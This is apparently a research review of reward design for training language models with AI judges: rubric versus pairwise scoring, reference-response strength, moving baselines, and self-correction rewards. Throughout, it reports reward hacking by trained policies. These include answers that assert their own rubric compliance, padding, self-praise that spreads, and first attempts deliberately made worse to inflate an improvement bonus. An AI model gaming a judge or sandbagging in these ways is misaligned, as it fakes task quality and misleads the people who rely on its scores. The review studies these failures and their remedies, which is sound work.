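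*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search the web and write reports. At first, a judge read each report alone and marked each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half the scores were close to the maximum, which made good reports hard to tell from poor ones. The researchers suspect that a judge leans toward high marks when it has nothing to compare a report with, and they switched to scoring each report next to a reference report. Because the problem they found was poor discrimination by the judge, it isn't evidence that a policy had learned to exploit the judge.

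A list of weighted criteria like theirs is a rubric, and training on rubric scores can fail outright. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained first to imitate answers written to satisfy rubrics, and then on rubric scores. A search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers after 600 steps on science questions for claims about their own quality or compliance. One answer received a perfect score even though it mentioned the required derivation without giving it. It also included a claim that it was at least 7,000 words long.

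The researchers then regraded the flagged answers, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 points on average.

Rubric scores alone don't explain this failure. A second model was trained on the same kind of reward, but only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. In its first stage of training, this model had received a teacher's feedback on every token of its own answers, whereas the first model had copied finished answers. Copying answers written to fit a rubric may have taught the first model to talk about the rubric.

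Less blatant judging errors also accumulate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had three frontier models check the training judge's marks on criteria the trained model had just started to pass. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three checkers rejected 39% of these new passes early in medical training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

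But a better judge can't repair a poor rubric. The three frontier models also compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something.

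The judges compared two answers in both cases, so the criteria, not the format, changed the winner. The result also shows that judges who compare answers don't always favour the longer one.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Cao and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise drop the pair. If a judge always picks the first answer, all its pairs are dropped. Swapping doesn't correct for biases about length or tone, which are the same in either order. Tripathi and colleagues' judges also saw both orders, and comparisons still flipped 35% of the time. Some noise also remains, since a judge that chose at random would pick the same answer both times in half of the pairs.

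To discourage padding, Cao and colleagues give the largest reward to the shortest winning answer. A winner twice as long gets half the reward, while the penalty for losing is the same at any length. If a short answer wins half its comparisons, an answer twice as long has to win two thirds of them to earn the same average reward. *SERL* (2025) also rewards shorter winners more, and compares only answers of similar length. Such rules suit conversation better than tasks that need long answers. Cao and colleagues didn't test the length rule or the order swap separately, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

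The Chinese developer MiniMax encountered length bias in a large training run. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on one of its reasoning models, describes a pairwise reward for tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing. The reward was 1 if the judge rated the policy's answer better than a stored reference answer, 0 if it rated them similar and −1 if it rated the policy's answer worse. The judge favoured long answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

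MiniMax trained the judge on answers of many lengths and on adversarial examples, but these precautions often failed once the policy started training. The team therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. The report includes no measurement of how much this helped, but it suggests that a judge can pass every test on stored answers and still fail once a policy optimises against it.

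In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of monitoring. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add a penalty, which a second model applies to every answer until the habit disappears.

Without penalties, about 60% of a counselling model's replies came to start with "Okay", and nearly all of a fiction model's stories contained the word "galactic". The penalties raised scores on outside benchmarks:

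| | Best version, no penalties | Best version, penalties | Late in training, no penalties | Late in training, penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Fiction | 58.9 | 62.1 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The gain was larger late in training, when reward hacking is at its worst. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found didn't prevent reward hacking.

For maths, Kenton and colleagues had more success with a critic than with a second solution. The same model also plays the critic, which argues against the solution and earns the share of votes that the solution loses. With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for longer with the critic. A critic can point to the faulty step, whereas a second solution helps only if the judge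 works out why the two disagree. The critic needs a word limit because, without one, it learned to win by writing more.

For rubrics, Wang, Shi and colleagues had a judge quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. They used this method for their final evaluation. Whether it would remain reliable as a training reward is an open question.

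Rewards that a program computes need a different remedy, because the program may check only a small part of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that combine a request with constraints. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers, it returned little more than five digits and received full credit.

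CALIF uses the starting model as a reference. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then measures the per-token probability the starting model assigns to each answer when given only the request. During training, a new answer gets a bonus if its probability falls between those two values and it meets at least one constraint. An answer below that range gets only the ordinary reward. An answer above it gets no reward, because a policy can make text highly predictable by repeating itself.

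Averaged over five model set-ups, the results were:

| | Constraints satisfied (0–100) | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Program's reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF prevented the loss of quality but gave up more than half of the gain in constraints satisfied.

### Which format for which task

For maths and other problems with a right answer, judging each answer on its own is safer, preferably with a program. A forced choice between two correct solutions can only reward style. If a judge has to decide, giving it a critic seems more useful than giving it a second solution to compare.

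Comparison is the better default for stories, role-play and other work where quality is a matter of degree, because separate ratings bunch together and miss real differences. The judge should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to declare a tie, although Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that it will seldom do so. Someone also needs to keep checking what the winning answers have in common.

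Long factual answers, such as medical advice and research reports, need both a rubric and a comparison made without it. The rubric can catch omissions, and the comparison can catch padding and errors that few of the rubric's criteria penalise.

This advice is tentative because the evidence is mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites studies in which training on pairs worked better than training on single values for mathematical reasoning and for ranking speech quality. It also cites a study on Atari games in which neither was consistently better.

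A properly matched experiment still seems to be missing. It would train copies of one policy with the same judge model, the same prompts and the same number of judgements. Only the format would vary:

- a score for each answer
- a forced choice between two of the policy's answers
- the same choice with ties allowed
- a choice between the policy's answer and a fixed reference response

The last format matters most for baselines, and none of the training studies above tests it against single scores. A study that did so could use maths problems with a hidden answer key for half the prompts and writing tasks graded by people for the other half.

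The researchers should also compare the formats at points where the judge's reward has risen by the same amount, since Kenton and colleagues' policy may have started exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner only because it was learning faster.

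## How strong the reference responses should be

If a trainer rewards a policy only for beating fixed reference responses, the policy learns as little when it loses every comparison as when it wins every one. Expert answers set a high standard, but they may be too strong for a policy that can't yet beat any of them.

The choice matters only for some rewards. Under the plain centred reward d, the best policy is the same whatever the references score.

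### How much a win or a loss can teach

If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the policy wins on a given prompt with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The variance is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1, and *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such prompts carry no learning signal.

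Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, work out how the variance enters the update. Under GRPO, the gradient from one prompt has length

√(p(1 − p)) × ‖average ∇log π over wins − average ∇log π over losses‖

The first factor is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.1 when p is 1%. The second measures how differently the winning and losing answers would move the policy.

An evenly matched reference is useful only if the judge can tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Suppose the reference is exactly as good as the policy's answers and the judge picks between them at random. The policy wins half the time, so the variance of the reward is at its maximum, but winning answers are no different on average from losing ones, so the expected update is zero.

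Tests on problems with a right answer mostly support choosing middling difficulty. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to pick the maths questions on which the policy's results would vary most. With this selection, five models needed 28–64% fewer steps to reach the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Another method, which picked questions near a target success rate, did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models, so middling difficulty doesn't guarantee a gain.

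Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, changed the difficulty of each task instead. If the policy succeeded in only one or two of eight attempts, it got a head start by trying again from partway through a successful attempt. If it succeeded in six or seven, it got a handicap by trying again from partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Qwen3-14B matched the ordinary run's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. In a maths test with a smaller model, training converged after 211 steps without these changes, 186 with head starts alone, and 110 with both, so much of the gain depended on making easy tasks harder.

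A trainer could get a similar effect by using a weaker reference where the policy mostly loses and a stronger one where it mostly wins. The 85th-percentile reference that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness is a simple version of this. If the percentile estimate is right, the policy starts with a win rate of about 15% on every prompt and has plenty of room to improve.

How strong the references can be also depends on the shape of the reward. When the policy scores far below the reference, the sigmoid reward is almost flat, but log-sigmoid still rises nearly as fast as the difference between their scores. A trainer who has expert references and a reward model could therefore switch to log-sigmoid instead of looking for weaker references, though this doesn't work with a judge that only picks a winner.

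The reference that best defines the goal may be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward variance strongly predicts how fast a policy improves. Within a fixed training budget, a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one if it gives most answers similar scores. In some settings, this happened even when the more accurate reward was the one that defined success. Different language models also did best with different reward models. Likewise, a reference that suits one policy may be too strong or too weak for another.

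### When the policy always loses

Xie and colleagues used references that were too strong when training their report-writing agents. After scores for single reports bunched near the maximum, they had a teacher model write a report for each task and gave the policy 1 for beating it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy's early reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so the judge scored nearly all of them 0, which made the scores useless for reinforcement learning and for selecting examples to imitate.

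Their solution keeps the strong reference but measures how far behind the policy is. The judge reads both reports together and gives each one a score from 0 to 10 on every item in the task's rubric. A weighted average turns these into a total J between 0 and 1 for each report, and the comparison score is

J(candidate) / (J(candidate) + J(reference))

Two equally good reports give 0.5. If the teacher's report has a total of 0.80 and the policy's has 0.68, the comparison score is 0.68/1.48, or 0.459. Xie and colleagues then convert the score into one of five reward levels:

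| Comparison score | Candidate's total as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90–100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82–90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74–82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The report in the example earns 0.5. Against the same reference, reports with totals of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.85 would earn 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A win-or-lose reward would give 0 to all of these reports except the last.

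The reward stops rising once the policy matches the teacher, so it gives no incentive to do better. It is zero for any report with less than 74% of the teacher's total, so the policy has to start reasonably close to the teacher. Xie and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate reports with comparison scores of at least 0.475.

The ratio depends on how generous the judge is, which is a weakness. If a strict judge gives the two reports 0.30 and 0.40, the comparison score is 0.429 and the reward is 0.25. If a lenient judge adds 0.50 to both totals, the comparison score is 0.471 and the reward is 0.5, although the gap is the same. A centred reward would be the same in both cases. The inflated scores that spoiled the first attempt could therefore still weaken this one.

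Reinforcement learning substantially improved the agents' results on report-writing benchmarks. However, the four main criteria in the training rubrics came from one of those benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench. Xie and colleagues give no benchmark results for the schemes they abandoned, so it is unclear how much the ratio contributed to the improvement.

### A reference inside the group

Another way to use a strong reference is to place it among the policy's own answers. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train writing models this way, without a judge. They fine-tune a copy of the model on good writing and reward the policy for text to which this copy assigns high probability. A correction gives extra credit for words that the fine-tuning made more likely, because otherwise the policy drifts toward bland, predictable text. For each prompt, the policy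 writes eight answers, and the researchers add the dataset's answer to the GRPO group as a ninth to raise the group's average reward, so that trivial answers fall below it.

Raising the average can't do much by itself. Suppose two of the policy's answers earn −1.2 and −0.8, and the dataset's answer earns −0.4. Without the dataset's answer, the policy's answers differ from the group average by −0.2 and +0.2. With it, they differ by −0.4 and 0. Both differences are lower, but the gap between them is still 0.4, and by the invariance proof the expected update keeps the same direction. The extra answer also changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which changes the weight of each prompt. The effect could be larger if the trainer also updates the policy on the text of the dataset's answer, because an above-average reward would then train the policy to imitate it.

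When Wang, Hou and colleagues removed the reference from the group, seven of nine writing scores fell and two rose slightly. The largest drop, on open-ended questions, was from 81.1 to 78.2, and the average drop was 0.7 points. Removing the correction for bland text lowered scores by 1.6 points on average. The reference seems to help a little, but the reward here is a model's own probabilities, so the result may not carry over to training with a judge.

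### Learning from two weak answers

The best evidence that weak answers can be useful comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). It uses DPO, which trains on stored pairs of answers, to improve Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The standard data for this model, the Tülu 3 preference dataset, contains answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Rating those answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

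Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and the even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge compare each pair. This assumption matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K (school maths) |
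|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference dataset | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best weak data beat the Tülu 3 data by 0.4 points on average, which is close enough to call a tie. The clearest single result is the 5.5-point gain on GSM8K from the Llama pairs, because Llama 3B itself scores only 75.7 there, slightly below the starting model. Some of the improvement from Qwen 3B's answers may be ordinary learning from a better model, because Qwen 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a harder set of problems, and the starting model scores 31.2.

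DPO can learn from weak pairs because it responds to the difference between the two answers. In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before this training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, at which point almost every word was a heading. The model learned from the pairs to use more headings but not when to stop. If two answers differ partly in style, the same process could produce a policy that overdoes the style.

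Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. The student and its two teachers are each a list of weights, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its weights in the direction

better teacher's weights − worse teacher's weights

with both lists scaled to the same length. This direction points partly toward the truth, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with many weights those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own and so rarely make them worse. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 weights.

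The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In that example, the same geometry gives a typical best result of about 80.2%. If training continues too long, the student's weights approach the difference between the teachers' weights, which classifies only about 57% of cases correctly, so the theorem limits the number of training steps. The language models improved by much more than the theorem guarantees, so the theory explains why weak pairs can help but not why they helped so much.

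In experiments with 21 pairings of Qwen models, a larger quality gap between preferred and rejected answers led to larger gains until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which they levelled off. Preferred answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the starting model, helped less than the size of the gap would suggest. Training the policy to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this trained the policy away from good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were better than its own.

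This evidence doesn't support rewarding a policy for beating a weak baseline, because both answers in each pair are fixed and nobody compares them with the policy's own. If a trainer instead gave Tülu-3-8B-SFT a reward of 1 for beating Qwen 1.5B's answer, Tülu would presumably win most comparisons from the start and have little left to learn.

### The opponent in an evaluation

Benchmark designers also have to choose how strong the reference should be. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, because comparing all pairs of models takes much more computation. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the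 one from all pairs.

Mid-strength models made the best anchors, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor changed the order of about 5 of the 231 pairs of models relative to the full comparison, while using o3, the strongest model, changed about 21. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better.

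A poor anchor also makes small differences harder to detect. On average, two models got different results against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3-mini, the best anchor. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. That means about 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

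Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the rank correlation with human preferences by 0.18 to 0.31, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because they tried 22 anchors but only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to be wider in a larger set.

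Inconsistent judges cause a separate problem. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circular preferences in AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke the expected order on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on more than 20% of prompts in both cases. Overall win rates never formed a circle when the judge saw both orders of each pair, but their sizes were inconsistent, and the ranking changed when Claude 3 Opus replaced Llama 3 70B as the baseline. Comparing all pairs of models raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

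These results complicate the advice to choose a reference about as strong as the policy. Comparisons between closely matched responses can best reveal a difference, but GPT-4-Turbo was also least consistent on them. A trainer who chooses such a reference should therefore check that the judge gives the same verdict when the comparison is repeated.

The anchor results also apply to choosing among saved versions of one policy. If several versions all beat the starting model 95% of the time, a stronger anchor that they beat about half the time should separate them better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" is relative to the models being compared. A good anchor for early versions may therefore be too weak for later ones. Updating the references along with the policy during training avoids this problem, but leaves no fixed standard for comparing versions.

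### What each kind of reference can certify

If the reference responses come from the starting model and a judge prefers the policy's answers clearly more than half the time, the policy has improved on the starting model by that judge's standard. Both models may still be poor, and the policy may have become worse on some kinds of prompt.

Comparing a policy's answers with its teacher's can show that the policy matches the teacher, but this takes many comparisons. If the policy wins 50 of 100, its true win rate could still be between 40% and 60%. With 400 comparisons, the range narrows to about 45–55%. Even a policy with a true win rate of 50% may differ from its teacher in important ways, such as writing more clearly but getting more facts wrong. The result also depends on the judge's standard. In Xie and colleagues' training, full reward meant that Qwen3-4B, a small model, had scored the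 policy's report at least as highly as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a single rubric. If the policy loses to its teacher, the comparison doesn't show whether the policy has improved.

Comparison with some references can't show whether a model has improved. If the starting model already beat the reference model, beating it after training doesn't show progress. In Wang, Hou and colleagues' method, an answer can score higher than the dataset's answer because it is more predictable, even if it isn't better written. The weak pairs in delta learning never include the policy's answers, so Geng and colleagues needed separate benchmarks to test whether the policy had improved.

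## What happens when the model's own outputs set the baseline

A stored reference gets easier to beat as the policy improves. Once the policy wins 99% of comparisons, a reward for winning hardly varies and provides little training signal. A moving baseline avoids this by taking the reference from the policy's current answers. If the reference is another answer from the same policy to the same prompt, the policy wins half the time on average (ignoring ties), however good it has become.

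When a policy is compared with its own current outputs, its win rate stays at one half, so the win rate can't show whether the policy is improving. A related scheme rewards a model for improving on its own first attempt, but the model can then raise its reward by making that attempt worse.

### Self-play and repeated rounds

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN, 2024) uses a loss like DPO's to make human-written answers more likely relative to answers from the policy's previous version. The new version then generates the losing answers for the next round. The policy stops improving when its answers are indistinguishable from the human ones. Iterated DPO has no such end point. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a judge picks a winner and a loser, DPO trains on the pair, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

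A simplified version shows how long such gains could last. Suppose that in each round the policy learns to reproduce the better of two of its own answers. After k rounds it matches best-of-n sampling from the starting model with n = 2^k. Its win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge, rises from 67% after one round to 80%, 89% and 94% after the next three. If the judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary pairs, then under Sriraman and Block's bound it could be wrong on up to 16% of these comparisons after four rounds, and on all of them after seven. The policy's win rate against its predecessor stays at 67% in every round, so tracking that rate would not reveal any such increase in errors.

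### Three current designs

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained models for creative writing. They first considered using a good answer from the previous round as the reference, but concluded that it would go out of date too quickly. Their method, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO), takes the reference from the current group instead:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, for example 16.
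2. The trainer picks one at random as the temporary reference.
3. A judge model reads each answer next to the reference, writes a critique and scores both from 0 to 10.
4. An answer earns +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these numbers directly, without GRPO's subtraction and division.
5. If the average reward in the group is above 0.6 or below −0.6, the trainer drops the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually weak or strong.

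The last step keeps only groups with 4 to 12 winners. If the judge ranks 16 answers consistently and without ties, the number of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, so this filter removes 44% of prompts.

Jia and colleagues applied BRPO to Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned on example answers. For comparison, they trained the same model using GRPO and an ordinary reward model. The last column gives the average length of passages that justify or praise the answer they appear in.

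| | WritingBench | Separate reward model | Answer length | Self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Ordinary reward model, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge, BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The GRPO policy's answers became mostly gibberish early in training, yet the policy has the highest score on WritingBench, a public benchmark. The separate reward model did not rate the gibberish highly, but Jia and colleagues had trained that model on answers to the same 211 prompts they used for this test.

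They also applied BRPO to a model that was already fine-tuned for writing. People preferred the result to the starting model in 47 of 166 cases and preferred the starting model in 13. When the BRPO version was compared with the same starting model trained using the ordinary reward model, people preferred the BRPO version in 28 cases and the other in 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same procedure for stories. One random story in each group is the pivot and earns 0, while the others earn +1 or −1 depending on whether the judge prefers them to the pivot. The training loss also includes a term for imitating passages from published novels, which gives the policy a fixed anchor that BRPO lacks.

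On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time and its starting model's 17.5% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1% and 25.4%. The trained model also beat another trained with an ordinary reward model, but that reward model agreed with professional screenwriters on only 54.1% of story pairs, compared with 68.3% for the pairwise judge, so the better judge may explain most of the difference.

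*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers to give agents that plan trips and do research online a finer signal than a win or a loss. In each group, the policy writes one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, like the test-time caption in Rennie and colleagues' method, and samples the other 15. A judge compares each sampled answer with the first one, in both orders, and the resulting scores seed a knockout tournament in which the top seed meets the bottom seed. Answers are ranked by how far they advance, with average scores breaking ties. The best answer gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. This takes 30 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

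To measure progress in travel planning, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the policy's answers with fixed answers from strong commercial models:

| Training | Group size | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the first answer only | 8 | 27.8% |
| Seeded tournament | 8 | 32.5% |
| Every pair compared | 8 | 32.9% |
| Seeded tournament | 16 | 41.8% |

GRPO with each answer scored separately stayed at 16.4%. On three public writing benchmarks, the average score was 72.2 for the starting model, 73.6 after GRPO and 80.3 after ArenaRL.

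The comparison with GRPO is not quite fair, because ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while GRPO's judge received only the final answer. Qwen3-Max, one of the two judges that measured the travel win rates, was also the training judge. Still, the 25-point gain is too large to dismiss, and the automatic verdicts matched human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

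None of these studies isolates the effect of the moving baseline. That would require training the same policy twice with the same judge, once against stored answers and once against the policy's own current answers.

### When the whole group gets worse

Suppose a policy's three answers to a prompt score 8, 6 and 7 early in training, and three later answers to it score 4, 2 and 3. The later answers are worse, but each of the following methods gives them the same rewards as the earlier ones. Subtracting the group average gives +1, −1 and 0. BRPO, with the third answer as the reference, gives the first +1 and the second −1. A tournament gives 1, 0 and 0.5. In ArenaRL, the average reward in a full group is always 0.5, whether the policy is getting better or worse.

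The moving baseline hides such a decline but doesn't cause it. Within each group, the better answer still gets a higher reward, and subtracting the group average barely changes the expected update. If all the answers get worse, the cause must be something else, such as a mistake by the judge that training amplifies.

For example, the judge might favor answers that end with self-praise. Self-praise then spreads until nearly every answer includes it and it no longer affects which answer wins. Correcting the judge at that point would help only slowly. If 1% of answers lack self-praise, a group of 16 contains such an answer only 15% of the time, so in most groups the corrected judge has no better answer to choose.

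Comparing the policy with an old reference that lacks the habit would reveal the problem, because the policy's win rate would fall once the judge was corrected. But this might not fix the problem, because if every answer in a group loses to the old reference, they all get the same reward and the policy still learns nothing from the group.

A tournament doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying the judge's random errors when a policy's answers become very similar, although Zhang, Chen and colleagues also hoped it would. It still gives the winner 1 and the last answer 0 even if all 16 are equally good.

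Evidence of progress therefore has to come from outside the training reward. All three studies provide some. BRPO and the storytelling method were evaluated with human ratings, and ArenaRL with fixed opponents and public benchmarks. The studies provide much less evidence about side effects. Jia and colleagues report that BRPO's answers are shorter than those from GRPO. Li and colleagues plot length and randomness during training for the judge, but not for the story writer. None of the three studies measures whether the policy's answers became less varied. This matters for fiction because a model could win every comparison by telling the same good story.

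A policy can also beat each of its predecessors without getting better overall if preferences go in circles.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In the designs so far, the policy has little to gain from writing a weak reference, because it can't predict which answer the trainer will pick. It has more to gain if the baseline is its own first attempt.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method for training models to find and fix their own mistakes. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right. Ordinary training on both attempts taught the model to give the best first answer it could and then not change it.

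SCoRe has two stages. Let r1 and r2 be the scores of the first and second attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the first stage, only r2 counts, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the starting model's. In the second stage, both scores count, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of α × (r2 − r1), with α = 10.

Added up over both attempts, the second-stage reward is

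r1 + r2 + 10 × (r2 − r1) = 11 × r2 − 9 × r1

so a right first answer lowers the total. The table compares this sum with two simpler rewards:

| First answer | Second answer | r2 − r1 | r2 − 0.5 × r1 | 11 × r2 − 9 × r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the sum could earn 2 by answering correctly twice, or 11 by withholding the correct answer until its second attempt. SCoRe's final accuracies on mathematics problems, 60.0% for first answers and 64.4% for second answers, give an average total of 1.68. A model that always failed on purpose at first would earn more than that if just 16% of its second answers were right. In general, the weight on r1 is 1 − α, so a weak first answer can increase the total once α exceeds 1.

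SCoRe avoids this because it credits each attempt only with its own reward, not with the sum. The first attempt's reward is r1, and the bonus affects only the second. r1 is fixed by the time the model writes its second answer, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update, as with any baseline. On average, the bonus therefore gives the second attempt's score 11 times its normal weight.

This protection is easy to lose because many reinforcement learning methods also credit an action with later rewards, multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, the first attempt would be trained on 8.8 × r2 − 7 × r1. Kumar and colleagues tried a factor of 0.8, but with α = 1, which leaves a small positive weight on r1. In that run, the model did not learn to revise, which is the usual failure.

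Their results show no sign of deliberately weak first answers:

| | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Trained on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The bonus raised second-answer accuracy and left first-answer accuracy nearly unchanged. On HumanEval, a programming test, second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a drop of about two problems.

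The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The paper's headline figure for mathematics is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4. Most of that improvement reflects how often the starting model changed its own right answers to wrong ones. The accuracy of SCoRe's final answers is only 2.6 points higher than that of the first answers from a model trained on single answers.

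### Do models lower their own baseline?

Two later papers report that they do, both in set-ups where the first attempt is also rewarded for the improvement. A third warns of the risk.

Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to draw a box around part of an object, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a first box, criticises it and draws a final one. Both boxes earn a reward for overlapping the correct box, and the final box earns a bonus for any overlap above a baseline. The baseline is the first box's overlap or a level based on another strong model's box, whichever is higher. When the baseline left out the other model's box, the first box's overlap collapsed toward zero.

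Simple arithmetic shows why rewarding the first box wasn't enough. Suppose the three rewards have equal weight, the final box scores 0.8, and the other model sets a level of 0.5:

| Score of the first box | Total without the other model | Total with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

Without the other model, a bonus makes up for any reward the model loses on the first box, so the model has no incentive to draw that box well. When the other model is included, a first box that scores below 0.5 lowers the total reward. Above 0.5, the bonus still cancels the loss, so the model has no incentive to improve the first box further.

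Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that a model rewarded only for r2 − r1, its second answer's score minus its first's, may make its first answer worse to widen the gap. The reward in their method, CoCoS, works out to r2 − 0.5 × r1. This still gives a higher reward to a wrong answer followed by a right one than to two right answers, yet they report better first answers after training.

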